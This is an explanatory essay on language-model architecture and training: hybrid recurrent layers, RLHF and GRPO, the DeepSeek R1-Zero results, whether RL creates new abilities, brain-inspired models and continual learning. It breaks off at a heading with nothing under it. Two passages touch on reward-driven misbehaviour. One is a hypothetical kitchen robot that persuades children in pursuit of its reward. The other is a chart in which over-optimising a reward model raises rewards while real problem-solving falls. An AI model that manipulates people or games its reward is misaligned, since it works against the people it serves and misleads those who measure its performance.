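Writers disagree about whether hybrids are transformers. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls K3 a mixture-of-experts transformer. Merrill and colleagues list hybrids among "non-transformer language models" and describe switching to them as a move to a fundamentally different architecture. But they also say that a Gated DeltaNet head fits seamlessly into Olmo 3, because it takes the usual queries, keys and values and returns the usual kind of vector.

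In K3.1 Pro, three-quarters of the layers are recurrent and the rest attend to a selection of tokens, so no layer works like the attention layers of 2017. The model keeps modified forms of the stack, the residual connections and the feed-forward step, and it still uses pretraining on text, post-training and frozen weights.

Retraining experiments at smaller scale give a rough idea of how much a hybrid model would lose without recurrence or attention. Removing recurrence from Kimi Linear's design raised perplexity by about 2%, and removing attention from Olmo's best design left a model that still beat the transformer. So each kind of layer can mostly substitute for the other in predicting ordinary text. In machine translation, that kind of overlap came before replacement. But attention is better at exact recall, and recurrence needs much less computation on long texts. If exact recall remains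 valuable, as it certainly will to people who use these models on contracts and program code, the combination could last, as search and evaluation have in chess.

Recurrence could still replace more of attention. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) distinguishes two ways developers now use recurrent layers. One keeps a few layers of softmax attention, as K3 does. The other combines the recurrent layers with sliding-window attention only, so the model's total memory stays constant however long the text is, and anything older than the window survives only in the recurrent state. If a leading system used the second design and matched the others on long documents, it would be fair to say that recurrence had replaced attention over long distances, even if the model were still called a transformer. Its training objective and the source of its goals would still be those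 of a language model.

How far the trend extends among the strongest models is unknown. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the architecture of their leading systems, and Moonshot itself ranked two closed models ahead of K3. When Olmo Hybrid came out, Lambert put the chance that at least one of the three leading closed models used recurrent layers at about even, which he called a total guess. He reasoned that the gains in training efficiency would be hard to pass up if they hold at the largest scale, but that the closed labs may already have an unpublished method that is just as efficient.

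## Did reinforcement learning join the language-model recipe or change it?

Mixture-of-experts layers, sparse attention and recurrent layers changed how language models compute, but the models still learned mainly from text. In reinforcement learning, a system instead learns by trying things and becoming more likely to repeat whatever is rewarded. For much of the 2010s this looked like a separate route to general intelligence, and DeepMind built its reputation on it.

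### AlphaZero and the case for reward alone

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined imitation with reinforcement learning. Its network first learned to predict human moves in about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, introduced in 2017, learned without human games. It started from random play and won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. A few weeks later, AlphaZero used essentially the same method for chess, shogi and Go.

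AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns a probability p for each legal move and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. It learns in a loop:

1. Before each move, a search guided by p and v explores several hundred continuations and arrives at better move probabilities, π.
2. The program picks a move using π and plays on until the game ends with result z.
3. Gradient descent lowers (z − v)² − Σ π log p, which pulls v towards the real result and p towards the search's choices.

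A better network makes the next search stronger, so the network always has a slightly better player to learn from. Self-play also guarantees useful feedback. However weak the program is, its opponent is equally weak, so it wins some games and loses others. A beginner who played only grandmasters would lose every time and learn little from the results.

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton generalised from such successes in the paper *Reward is enough*, proposing that an agent acquires the abilities people associate with intelligence because those abilities help it earn reward. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need to tell clean plates from dirty ones and remember where things go. To keep the kitchen as clean as possible, it might also need to persuade children to make less mess.

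The proposal leaves open how much experience the agent would need. Waymo's driving system, which learns from experience, has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation, according to Transformer, while a learner driver in Florida needs 50 supervised hours. Go can be simulated perfectly because its rules fit on a page, and nobody disputes who won, but most jobs have neither a perfect simulator nor an undisputed measure of success.

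### Learning from people's preferences

Developers first applied reinforcement learning to language models to make them pleasant to use. A pretrained model may continue a question with three more questions, because web pages sometimes do that. Developers usually train it first on examples of good answers, which is still imitation, and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced RLHF in 2017 for simulated robots and video games, and OpenAI made it famous with InstructGPT in 2022.

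In RLHF, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which one they prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

With scores of 3 and 1, the chance is 0.88. Training raises the scores of answers that people chose and lowers the others. The developers then update the language model itself, known in reinforcement learning as the policy, to maximise

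average r(answer) − β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. The penalty keeps the model close to the reference copy, which is necessary because the reward model is only roughly right. A chart in the supplement to DeepSeek's *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), shows that when training pushed too hard on such a reward model, the answers earned higher rewards but solved fewer programming contest problems.

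RLHF was a clear case of absorption. It left the network, the pretraining and most of the ability unchanged. Byrnes told Liron he had heard that RLHF makes models friendlier but somewhat less sharp.

### Eight answers to one question

Preferences are subjective, but a mathematical answer or a computer program can earn a reward of 1 for being correct and 0 otherwise, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 how much RLVR could achieve, but OpenAI kept its method private. DeepSeek published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), including the algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

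For each question, the model writes a group of G answers, and software gives each one a reward rᵢ. GRPO then calculates an advantage, which compares the answer with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose that the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages depend only on how many answers were right:

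| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare correct answer. When every answer to a question is wrong, the standard deviation of the rewards is zero and the software sets the advantages to zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. This hardly ever happens in self-play, where a weak model plays an equally weak opponent, but the difficulty of a mathematics problem doesn't adjust to the model.

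The update then maximises

(1/G) Σ min[ ρᵢAᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ] − β × KL

where ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Raising ρ for the two correct answers increases the sum, and so does lowering it for the six wrong ones. The clip function limits ρ to a range, so that a single update gains nothing by moving further. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first stage, a very loose limit that takes effect only after a probability has grown elevenfold.

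GRPO has no value function, or critic. The older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains one as a second network, usually about as large as the language model, to estimate the eventual reward from a half-finished answer. DeepSeek dropped this network to save memory and computation, and argued that its estimates are unreliable for long reasoning because the language model may later notice a mistake and revise what it wrote. In a test on mathematics problems, PPO came close to GRPO only after careful tuning. So this form of reinforcement learning joined the language-model recipe without a critic, the part that matters most in Byrnes's account of the brain.

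### R1-Zero

DeepSeek's main experiment, R1-Zero, started from the pretrained weights of DeepSeek-V3 and skipped the usual training on human-written answers, because the company suspected that human examples might restrict what the model would try. DeepSeek used a short template to prompt the model to reason first and then answer. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for following the format, without judging the reasoning itself.

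At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, 512 in all. Answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and up to 65,536 after step 8,200. Training ran for 10,400 steps, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers in total.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Human competitors average 37.8%. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "check", "mistake" and "however" became five to seven times as frequent. The model rarely used "wait" to interrupt itself early in training, but did so often after step 8,000. The training did not directly reward longer answers or the use of these words.

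The AIME result may be slightly inflated, because V3's pretraining data extended to July 2024, some months after the exam. DeepSeek removed texts that shared runs of ten words with test questions, but it admits this cannot catch paraphrases. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese olympiad held after the cutoff, so contamination probably explains little of the gain.

Taking away one part at a time, as for any mixed system, gives roughly this for AIME:

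| System | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pretrained V3 | 15.6% |
| V3 with ordinary post-training | 39.2% |
| R1-Zero | 77.9% |
| The same reinforcement learning from random weights | presumably about 0% |

No one ran the last version. A network with random weights would almost never write a correct solution, so every advantage would be zero and training would never start. The model needed pretraining to score at all, and reinforcement learning then roughly doubled the score that ordinary post-training had reached.

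R1-Zero was a poor general assistant. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and it won 24.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek brought back human-style examples and preference rewards alongside RLVR. That raised the AlpacaEval score to 87.6%, while AIME accuracy hardly changed, at 79.8%.

### How much training is reinforcement learning?

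The addition was inexpensive for DeepSeek. Training R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek values at $294,000. That total includes the preparation of examples and the 101,000 GPU-hours used for R1-Zero. V3 had taken about 2.8 million GPU-hours by the company's own account, so R1 added about 5%. These figures exclude failed experiments and staff.

Reinforcement learning's share of training compute has grown since, although the leading companies rarely publish it. At the Grok 4 launch in July 2025, xAI indicated that it had spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. In 2026 the publication *Transformer* credited reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats it as central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026.

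Compute is a poor measure of how much a model learns, though. Most of the compute in RLVR goes into generating answers, and each long answer gets only one score. R1-Zero was trained on 5.3 million scored answers, while its base model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, or about 2.8 million tokens per score.

### Does it create abilities or bring them out?

If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts before RLVR and nearly always afterwards, it is unclear whether training taught it a new ability. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A large gain in pass@1 with no gain in pass@1000 suggests that the model already had the ability and that training made it reliable.

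Yue and colleagues found this pattern in 2025, and it started the current debate. RLVR-trained models did better on the first attempt, but the pretrained models overtook them when each model had hundreds of attempts per problem. With up to 1,024 attempts, at most 1% of the problems on two mathematics tests were solved only by the trained models. DeepSeek had already interpreted its own result similarly. It wrote that pretrained checkpoints hold substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that V3's pretraining data contained many worked solutions, including some that OpenAI's models had written and people had posted online. Reinforcement learning could then pick out the good solutions.

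Later experiments support this for short training runs and small models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 primary-school mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they had started from. He split each gain in accuracy into three parts:

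- finishing, when the model answers before it runs out of tokens
- reliability, when it is right more often once it finishes
- reach, when it solves problems that the original got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse

On mathematics and physics, solving problems beyond the original models' reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Under tight length limits, 82% of the change came from finishing answers, and the original models closed most of that gap when they had more tokens. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved and confirmed 3.5% of those successes.

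But all 20 models started from models that could already reason at length, and several had learned from R1's own solutions, so reinforcement learning had already shaped their reasoning indirectly. Yang's results show that a further round of it adds few new abilities, but they are much weaker evidence of what R1-Zero gained from the round that produced those solutions.

The zero in the GRPO table is the main explanation for these results. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained small models on artificial tasks that required combining simple operations. Some models had mastered every operation but still failed to learn the combination, because they never wrote a complete solution. After a modest amount of training on worked combinations, they occasionally wrote one, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains. Qu concludes that one cannot tell whether reinforcement learning creates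 abilities or elicits existing ones without knowing what the starting model can already do.

The same thing happens in physics. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on problems where a familiar formula stops applying. The model learned all ten kinds of problem on which more than 10% of its attempts were correct before training, but only 6 of the 32 on which fewer than 0.5% were. Bringing out an ability can still be very useful. After training, a model with nine billion parameters matched the much larger DeepSeek V4 Flash on one set of these problems.

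The best evidence that RLVR can create something new comes from an artificial language, where researchers can check every step. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a transformer from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules. One rule might allow it to shorten "ae" to "c", and another "bc" to "a". The model then had to reduce long strings to a single letter within 256 tokens, but on the harder puzzles the ordinary steps didn't fit within that limit.

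During reinforcement learning, the model began to combine rules. It shortened "bae" to "a" in one step, for example, although no such step had appeared in its pretraining data. After about 12,500 iterations, these shortcuts were more common than the original steps. On the two hardest groups of puzzles, the pretrained model failed in all 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, while the model trained with reinforcement learning reliably solved them within 16 attempts. Qwen3-4B, a real language model, showed a similar effect when simplifying logic circuits.

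Part of the reason is that GRPO also trains on wrong answers. Suppose that in the group of eight, an invalid shortcut occurs in one of the two correct answers and four of the six wrong ones. The correct answer adds 1.73 and each wrong one subtracts 0.58, for a net push of about −0.6, so the model uses the shortcut less. If a valid shortcut occurs in both correct answers and two wrong ones, its net push is about +2.3. Training the model to copy only the correct answers would reinforce both shortcuts. When Abdulsalam and colleagues tried this, the model improved faster at first, then levelled off with many invalid steps.

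The token limit partly determines which puzzles are hard, and the pretrained model might have solved more of them the slow way with a longer limit. Some of the gain would then be finishing, in Yang's terms. But a model that finds a shorter valid method has still learned something, much like a child who moves from counting on fingers to remembering that seven and eight make fifteen.

The two sets of findings may be less opposed than they look. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), researchers argue that RLVR builds new abilities by improving small steps that the model can already do. Simple arithmetic shows how this could work. Assume that a solution needs a number of independent steps, and that training raises the chance of getting each step right from 60% to 95%:

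| Steps needed | Success per attempt before training | Chance of any success in 1,024 attempts before training | Success per attempt after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 99.8% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 3.7% | 36% |

Pass@1024 would show that the model already had the ability on the ten-step problem, but the same improvement would look like a new ability on the twenty-step problem. Real steps aren't independent, and models can go back and correct mistakes, but the calculation suggests that the answer depends partly on how long the test problems are.

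Reinforcement learning may get past the starting model's limits if training begins with problems the model sometimes solves and moves on to longer ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) sorts problems into those the model can solve, those it barely solves after many attempts, and those it never solves. ProRL, a 2025 study, reported that unusually long training let a model solve some problems it previously couldn't. Those longer runs are probably closer to what the largest companies do.

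### The thin layer

Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning elicits abilities the model already has. He told Liron that developers are "sprinkling a little bit of consequentialism on top" of imitation, where consequentialism means choosing actions because of their results. Byrnes accepted Liron's description of this as a "thin layer". If he is right, the success of RLVR is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning could do on its own.

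He gives several reasons for thinking RLVR adds so little. When a model predicts the wrong next token, pretraining supplies the right one, whereas RLVR only marks a long answer as good or bad once it is finished. The same amount of compute should therefore change the weights much less in RLVR. He also cites the finding that a pretrained model usually produces the RLVR-trained model's answer within a thousand attempts. Picking one answer out of about a thousand takes ten yes-or-no choices, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so RLVR contributed about ten bits of selection. A network with random weights would have perhaps one chance in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) of writing the answer, which makes pretraining's share more than 300 bits. Finally, he mentions papers that reproduced RLVR's gains with cleverer sampling and no reinforcement learning.

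The sampling argument has weakened since he made it in early 2026. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method, power sampling, which favours answers to which the pretrained model already assigns high probability. On the fairly easy MATH-500 set, power sampling raised accuracy by two to four points, while reinforcement learning raised it by more than ten. On harder AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent improvement. In a typical result, from the 2024 exam, Qwen3-4B scored 10.0% with ordinary sampling, 9.6% with power sampling and 23.1% after reinforcement learning.

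They then let the pretrained model write the answers and substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. Changing these tokens, about 4% of the total, recovered 90.5% of the gain across 120 AIME problems. Making the pretrained model start its answers with "Alright", the trained model's habitual opening, recovered 35% alone. Byrnes could fairly point out that the pretrained model still wrote 96% of the text, but the substituted tokens changed what it wrote next, and its own first choices at the same positions recovered far less. Reinforcement learning had supplied a few decisions that had a large effect. The experiment covered small models, so the percentages may not hold for large ones.

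The ten-bit estimate also depends on the length of the test problems. In the arithmetic above, training multiplies the chance of success on each step by 1.58, which is 0.66 bits. That adds up to 6.6 bits for a ten-step problem, about 13 for a twenty-step problem, and 66 for a hundred-step problem. Ten bits may therefore reflect the length of the problems that academics test more than RLVR's limit. RLVR's contribution would still be far below that of pretraining, which also grows with the length of the answer.

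The KL penalty used in training R1-Zero is another reason to doubt that reinforcement learning must remain a thin layer. In ordinary RLHF, this penalty keeps the model close to the copy it started from. DeepSeek instead replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, or about 26 times, because it expected the model to move far from its starting point. The penalty therefore limited how fast the model changed but set no fixed limit on how far it could move from that starting point.

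Liron's own objection was that agents built on this supposedly weak method were already taking over his work as a software engineer. He said a system that can imitate human reasoning might chain familiar steps together into almost anything. Byrnes answered that language models imitate what people do in minutes or perhaps hours much better than what they do over weeks and months. He added that companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialised training data and practice environments, with a heavy emphasis on coding, so success there may not carry over to other work. He also said he doesn't know the laboratories' secrets and isn't sure how much to trust papers from outside them.

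Byrnes allows that reinforcement learning could become more than a thin layer. If a model kept rewriting its own knowledge for years in a field without human examples, he thinks only results could determine which changes to keep. Reinforcement learning would then gradually replace imitation as the source of the system's ability, and in his view the system's motives would change too. This would resemble the history of attention, which was first added to translation models and later became their main mechanism. So far, developers have added reinforcement learning to the training objective and kept the transformer and pretraining.

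### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is a bet on leaving out the imitation from the start. Silver, who did his doctorate under Sutton, raised more than $1 billion for it in April 2026. It has no product and probably won't for some time. According to Transformer, Silver expects generative language, video and code to do well without him, and wants to build "a place where the full ambition of the reinforcement learning paradigm can flourish".

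The best argument for Silver's bet is the history of Go, where AlphaGo first learned from human games that later proved unnecessary. The language-model recipe has moved in the same direction. R1-Zero learned to reason without human demonstrations, and the first version of R1 trained on a small set of them scored only 59.0% on AIME, though further training recovered the loss. Silver proposes to remove the human text as well. A system that never imitated people need not be limited to what people know.

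The history of Go is also the main reason for doubt. Unlike a Go program playing itself, an agent in the open world has no equally weak opponent to guarantee that some of its attempts succeed, and it often has no automatic way to tell whether they did. Pretraining solves the first problem for language models by making early successes likely. Ineffable would need another source of early successes, such as simulated worlds that start easy and become harder, or a built-in curiosity that rewards the agent for learning something new. Byrnes thinks a solution exists because the brain is one, but he told Liron that today's reinforcement learning agents "kinda suck in many ways".

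A system trained this way would also start without any human language. If customers wanted to tell it what to do, the easiest solution might be to attach a language model. That would also produce a hybrid, but with reinforcement learning as the foundation and the language model as the addition.

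## Which brain-inspired ideas have been added, and can continual learning follow?

Reinforcement learning became part of how language models are trained, but without the value function that Byrnes considers central to the brain. Other ideas said to come from the brain have been absorbed more fully, although their connection to the brain is often doubtful. The longest lineage runs from a 1987 model of memory to the recurrent layers in Kimi K3.

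### Fast weights

In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut gave each connection in a neural network two weights instead of one. The slow weight held long-term knowledge, while the fast weight changed readily and then decayed towards zero. The connection's strength was the sum of the two. To test the idea on forgetting, they trained a network on a set of associations, then on new ones that damaged the old. Rehearsing only a few of the old associations brought back the whole set, because the fast weights took on values that cancelled the damage. The recovery lasted only until the fast weights decayed.

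In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a slow network that learned by gradient descent to set the fast weights of another network. At each step the slow network produced two patterns of activity, and multiplying every number in one by every number in the other gave the change to the fast weights. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) that linear attention updates its memory in a formally equivalent way, with keys and values as the two patterns. The equivalence holds only for attention without the softmax, so the 2017 transformer, which used softmax, was not a fast-weight network.

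The equivalence doesn't mean that today's layers came from the 1990s work. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), Jimmy Ba, Hinton and colleagues connected unnormalised attention to fast weights in 2016, a year before the transformer. But Katharopoulos and colleagues derived linear attention in 2020 to reduce the computation that ordinary attention needs on long texts.

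The older literature did make one practical difference. Schlag and colleagues studied how much a fast-weight memory could hold, concluded that purely additive updates overload it, and replaced them with the delta rule. In 2024 an MIT-led group found a way to train such layers in parallel. Gated DeltaNet and KDA, the recurrent layer in Moonshot's K3, build on that work.

Neuroscience contributed little beyond the starting idea. Synapses change over periods from milliseconds to years, which was a good reason to try more than one speed of learning. But none of the later steps relied on measurements of synapses, and someone who knew nothing about the brain could have designed K3's recurrent layers. Two engineers, Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff, published the delta rule in 1960 for adaptive circuits, and psychologists arrived at much the same rule in 1972 to explain conditioning in animals.

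### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, appealed to the brain much more directly. They pointed out that higher areas of the cortex work more slowly than lower ones and that feedback loops connect them. Their Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has a fast network f_L for detailed computation and a slow network f_H for planning. Given a puzzle x, it repeats this cycle twice:

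z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x), two times
z_H ← f_H(z_H + z_L), once

The software reads the answer from the slow state z_H. In an outer loop, the model starts again from its latest states and tries to improve its answer, up to 16 times. During training, each attempt gets a score and a weight update.

With 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle requires the solver to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. HRM also solved hard Sudokus on which the language models scored zero. Posts about it drew more than four million views. According to a footnote in the paper, the two modules do not correspond to specific brain rhythms.

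The organisation behind the benchmark then took the model apart. In ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, the researchers first confirmed that HRM works. It scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which they call impressive for its size, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Then they changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Effect on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of the same size replaces the two modules | Within about 5 points of HRM |
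| One round of refinement in the outer loop instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Eight passes through the outer loop instead of one | Accuracy doubles |
| Training on the 400 evaluation tasks' examples only | 31%, against 41% for the full training set |

Most of the gain came from the outer loop, which the paper had hardly discussed, and the hierarchy mattered little. The loop helped mainly during training. Even when limited to one pass to answer, a model trained with 16 passes scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

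Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, note that the substitute transformer had as many parameters as HRM but used less computation. The comparison therefore favours HRM, whose extra computation may explain part of its lead. They also added another level of recursion to HRM and two of its successors and found no consistent gain. However, every version solved almost nothing on their small training budget, so the result is little evidence about the hierarchy.

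*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) dropped HRM's biological framing and got better results. HRM's two modules were four-layer transformers. The paper's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaced them with one two-layer network and treated the two states as a draft answer and the working behind it. With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. A 5-million-parameter version scored 87.4% on hard Sudokus, compared with HRM's 55.0%. Merging the two states into one lowered the Sudoku score to 71.9%, so keeping them separate, as HRM did, still seemed useful.

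Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found out which part. They kept one state s and updated each of its numbers at a fixed rate a, between 1 and 1/49:

s ← (1 − a) s + a f(s + x)

A number with a rate of 1 holds only the latest result, while one with a rate of 1/49 averages over many steps. The model reads its answer from the slow half of the numbers. This version beat TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku and TRM's published ARC-AGI-1 result by 5.4 points. Glass and colleagues argue that slowness protects against memorising the training puzzles. A plain single state had scored more than 99% on the training puzzles but under 58% on new ones. Multiple speeds did help, but for a reason unrelated to planning. Engineers had also used the same kind of averaging in recurrent networks long before HRM.

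HRM has since entered a language model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, trained a model with a billion parameters for about $1,500 and reported scores close to those of models two to seven times its size. They changed the training objective as well as the architecture. Instead of predicting raw text, the model trained on pairs of instructions and answers, learned to predict only the answer, and could look at the whole instruction at once. The team's own ablation, with equal computation throughout, shows what each change was worth:

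| Version | MMLU (general exam) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, predicts instruction and answer | 40.6 | 48.4 |
| Transformer, predicts the answer only | 47.7 | 69.8 |
| The same, seeing the whole instruction at once | 53.2 | 75.1 |
| HRM in place of the transformer | 60.7 | 84.5 |

About 60% of the gain on MMLU and three-quarters of the gain on GSM8K came from changes unrelated to the brain. HRM led by four points on MMLU against a deeper transformer with three billion parameters and a similar computing budget. Public collections of instructions and answers often contain text written by larger models, in which case someone else had already paid part of the cost. *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) describes another attempt to put HRM's loop inside a small language model. No large developer is known to use it.

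### What has been added so far

HRM and fast weights are two of many ideas with some link to the brain. The table below compares the parts of Byrnes's account from the first section with widely used language models. Its sources are for the language-model side.

| Ingredient of brain-like AGI | Status | What language models have | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from random starting weights | Added | Pretraining usually begins this way | Merrill and colleagues |
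| One general method used throughout | Added | The same kind of layer repeats through the stack | Vaswani and colleagues |
| Learning by predicting input | Added | Prediction of the next token | Kaplan and colleagues |
| Reward as a training signal | Added | Human preferences and automatic checks, before release | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| A learned estimate of long-run value | Partly added | PPO trains a critic, GRPO doesn't | *DeepSeek-R1* |
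| Comparing plans before acting | Partly added | Written reasoning, with no separate value function to judge it | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Loops back to earlier stages of processing | Partly added | Each new token returns to the first layer; internal loops are mostly experimental | Wang and colleagues (*HRM-Text*) |
| Innate drives that supply reward throughout life | Absent | Checks and reward models that act only during training | *DeepSeek-R1* |
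| Learning throughout life | Absent | Weights that stay fixed after release | Transformer |

"Added" means that language models have the ingredient, not that anyone copied it from the brain. Engineers were predicting the next word for speech recognition decades before anyone proposed it as a theory of the cortex. The two missing ingredients concern what happens after release. If an ingredient acts during training, a developer can test it in a small training run and keep it if the scores rise. Learning throughout life, by contrast, would change how a released model behaves from one week to the next.

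### Why new learning destroys old learning

Continual learning takes more than leaving gradient descent running, because of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network learns new ones. For example, a network might have two weights, both equal to 1, and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2. Now it trains on a new fact, that (1, 0) should give 3. Because x₂ is 0 in the new example, gradient descent changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The network now gets the new example right, but it outputs 4 for (1, 1) instead of 2.

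The network can store both facts, with the weights 3 and −1. Training finds those weights if it alternates between the two facts, but not if it uses only the new one. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen observed this kind of forgetting in a network that learned to add 1 to other numbers and lost that ability when it learned to add 2.

Replay, which mixes old examples with new ones during training, is still among the most reliable remedies for forgetting. The brain may do something similar. In 1995 James McClelland and two colleagues proposed that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly. *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* gives a theoretical reason why replay works well. In general, a method that never forgets would need a perfect memory of the past and would have to solve a problem that has no known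 efficient algorithm. Methods that store old examples come closer to this ideal than methods that only limit changes to the weights. The result applies to a learner that never forgets, and people keep learning despite forgetting a great deal.

Developers also use replay to update language models. An article in the publication Transformer claimed that developers must retrain a model on everything it already learned plus the new material. A reader correctly objected that they can continue pretraining and mix in some older data. DeepSeek, for example, built V3.2 from V3.1's weights. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* warns against confusing such updates with continual learning. A company could train on its users' successful coding sessions every month, which might produce an excellent coding model, but the assistant still wouldn't learn from a user's Monday session in time for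 Tuesday.

Even a model that forgot nothing would still have to work out which parts of its experience were worth learning. A new employee does this when picking up a company's habits from a few weeks of scattered experience. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that the field spent its early years on the wrong problems.

### Notes and long context

The simplest approach to continual learning leaves the weights unchanged. The model writes notes on what it has learned, and software adds them to later conversations. Coding assistants and chatbots already do this, and a context of a million tokens can hold many notes.

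Mirac Suzgun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, in which a model keeps a running file of useful strategies as it works through a series of problems. In the game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 10% to 99% after it wrote a short Python program to search the combinations and saved it in its notes. GPT-4o improved lastingly from experience while its weights stayed frozen, but it could already write the program and mainly used the notes as a reminder to do so.

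*Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training models to take better notes. The reward would depend on how well later copies of the model perform with those notes on similar and dissimilar tasks, with a penalty for length so that the notes fit in the context window. The proposal includes no tests of this method and acknowledges a risk that the notes would become too dense for people to read.

### Memory modules

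A developer can also build a memory into the network, as Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni of Google did in *Titans* at the end of 2024. The delta rule corrects a matrix so that a key k returns the right value v. *Titans* replaces the matrix with a small network M of several layers and trains it while the model reads. For each piece of text, it computes the error ‖M(k) − v‖² and changes M's weights to reduce it. Surprising text produces a larger error, so it changes the memory more. A forgetting factor gradually erases old content.

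The team reported that Titans could find a single fact in texts of more than two million tokens and did better than ordinary transformers and recurrent models. An independent reimplementation, *Titans Revisited* (2025), found that the memory consistently improved on attention alone, but that the complete design didn't always beat established models. The memory covers only one text, so Titans is closer to an improved recurrent layer than to an assistant that remembers what happened last month.

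DeepSeek's Engram, from January 2026, shares its name with the neuroscience term for the physical trace of a memory, but it resembles a dictionary more than a brain. The module looks up the last few tokens, such as "Alexander the Great", in a very large table of learned vectors and adds the result to the network's own processing, so early layers don't have to work out what a common phrase refers to. DeepSeek compared a 27-billion-parameter model that used Engram with a mixture-of-experts model that had the same number of parameters and did the same amount of computation. The Engram model scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU and 5.0 points higher on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

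Engram is easy to add to a transformer, but its table stops changing when training ends. A developer could perhaps edit entries later, because each phrase has a known place in the table. Those edits would correct facts about particular phrases, but it is hard to see how they could teach the model a new skill.

### Changing the weights during use

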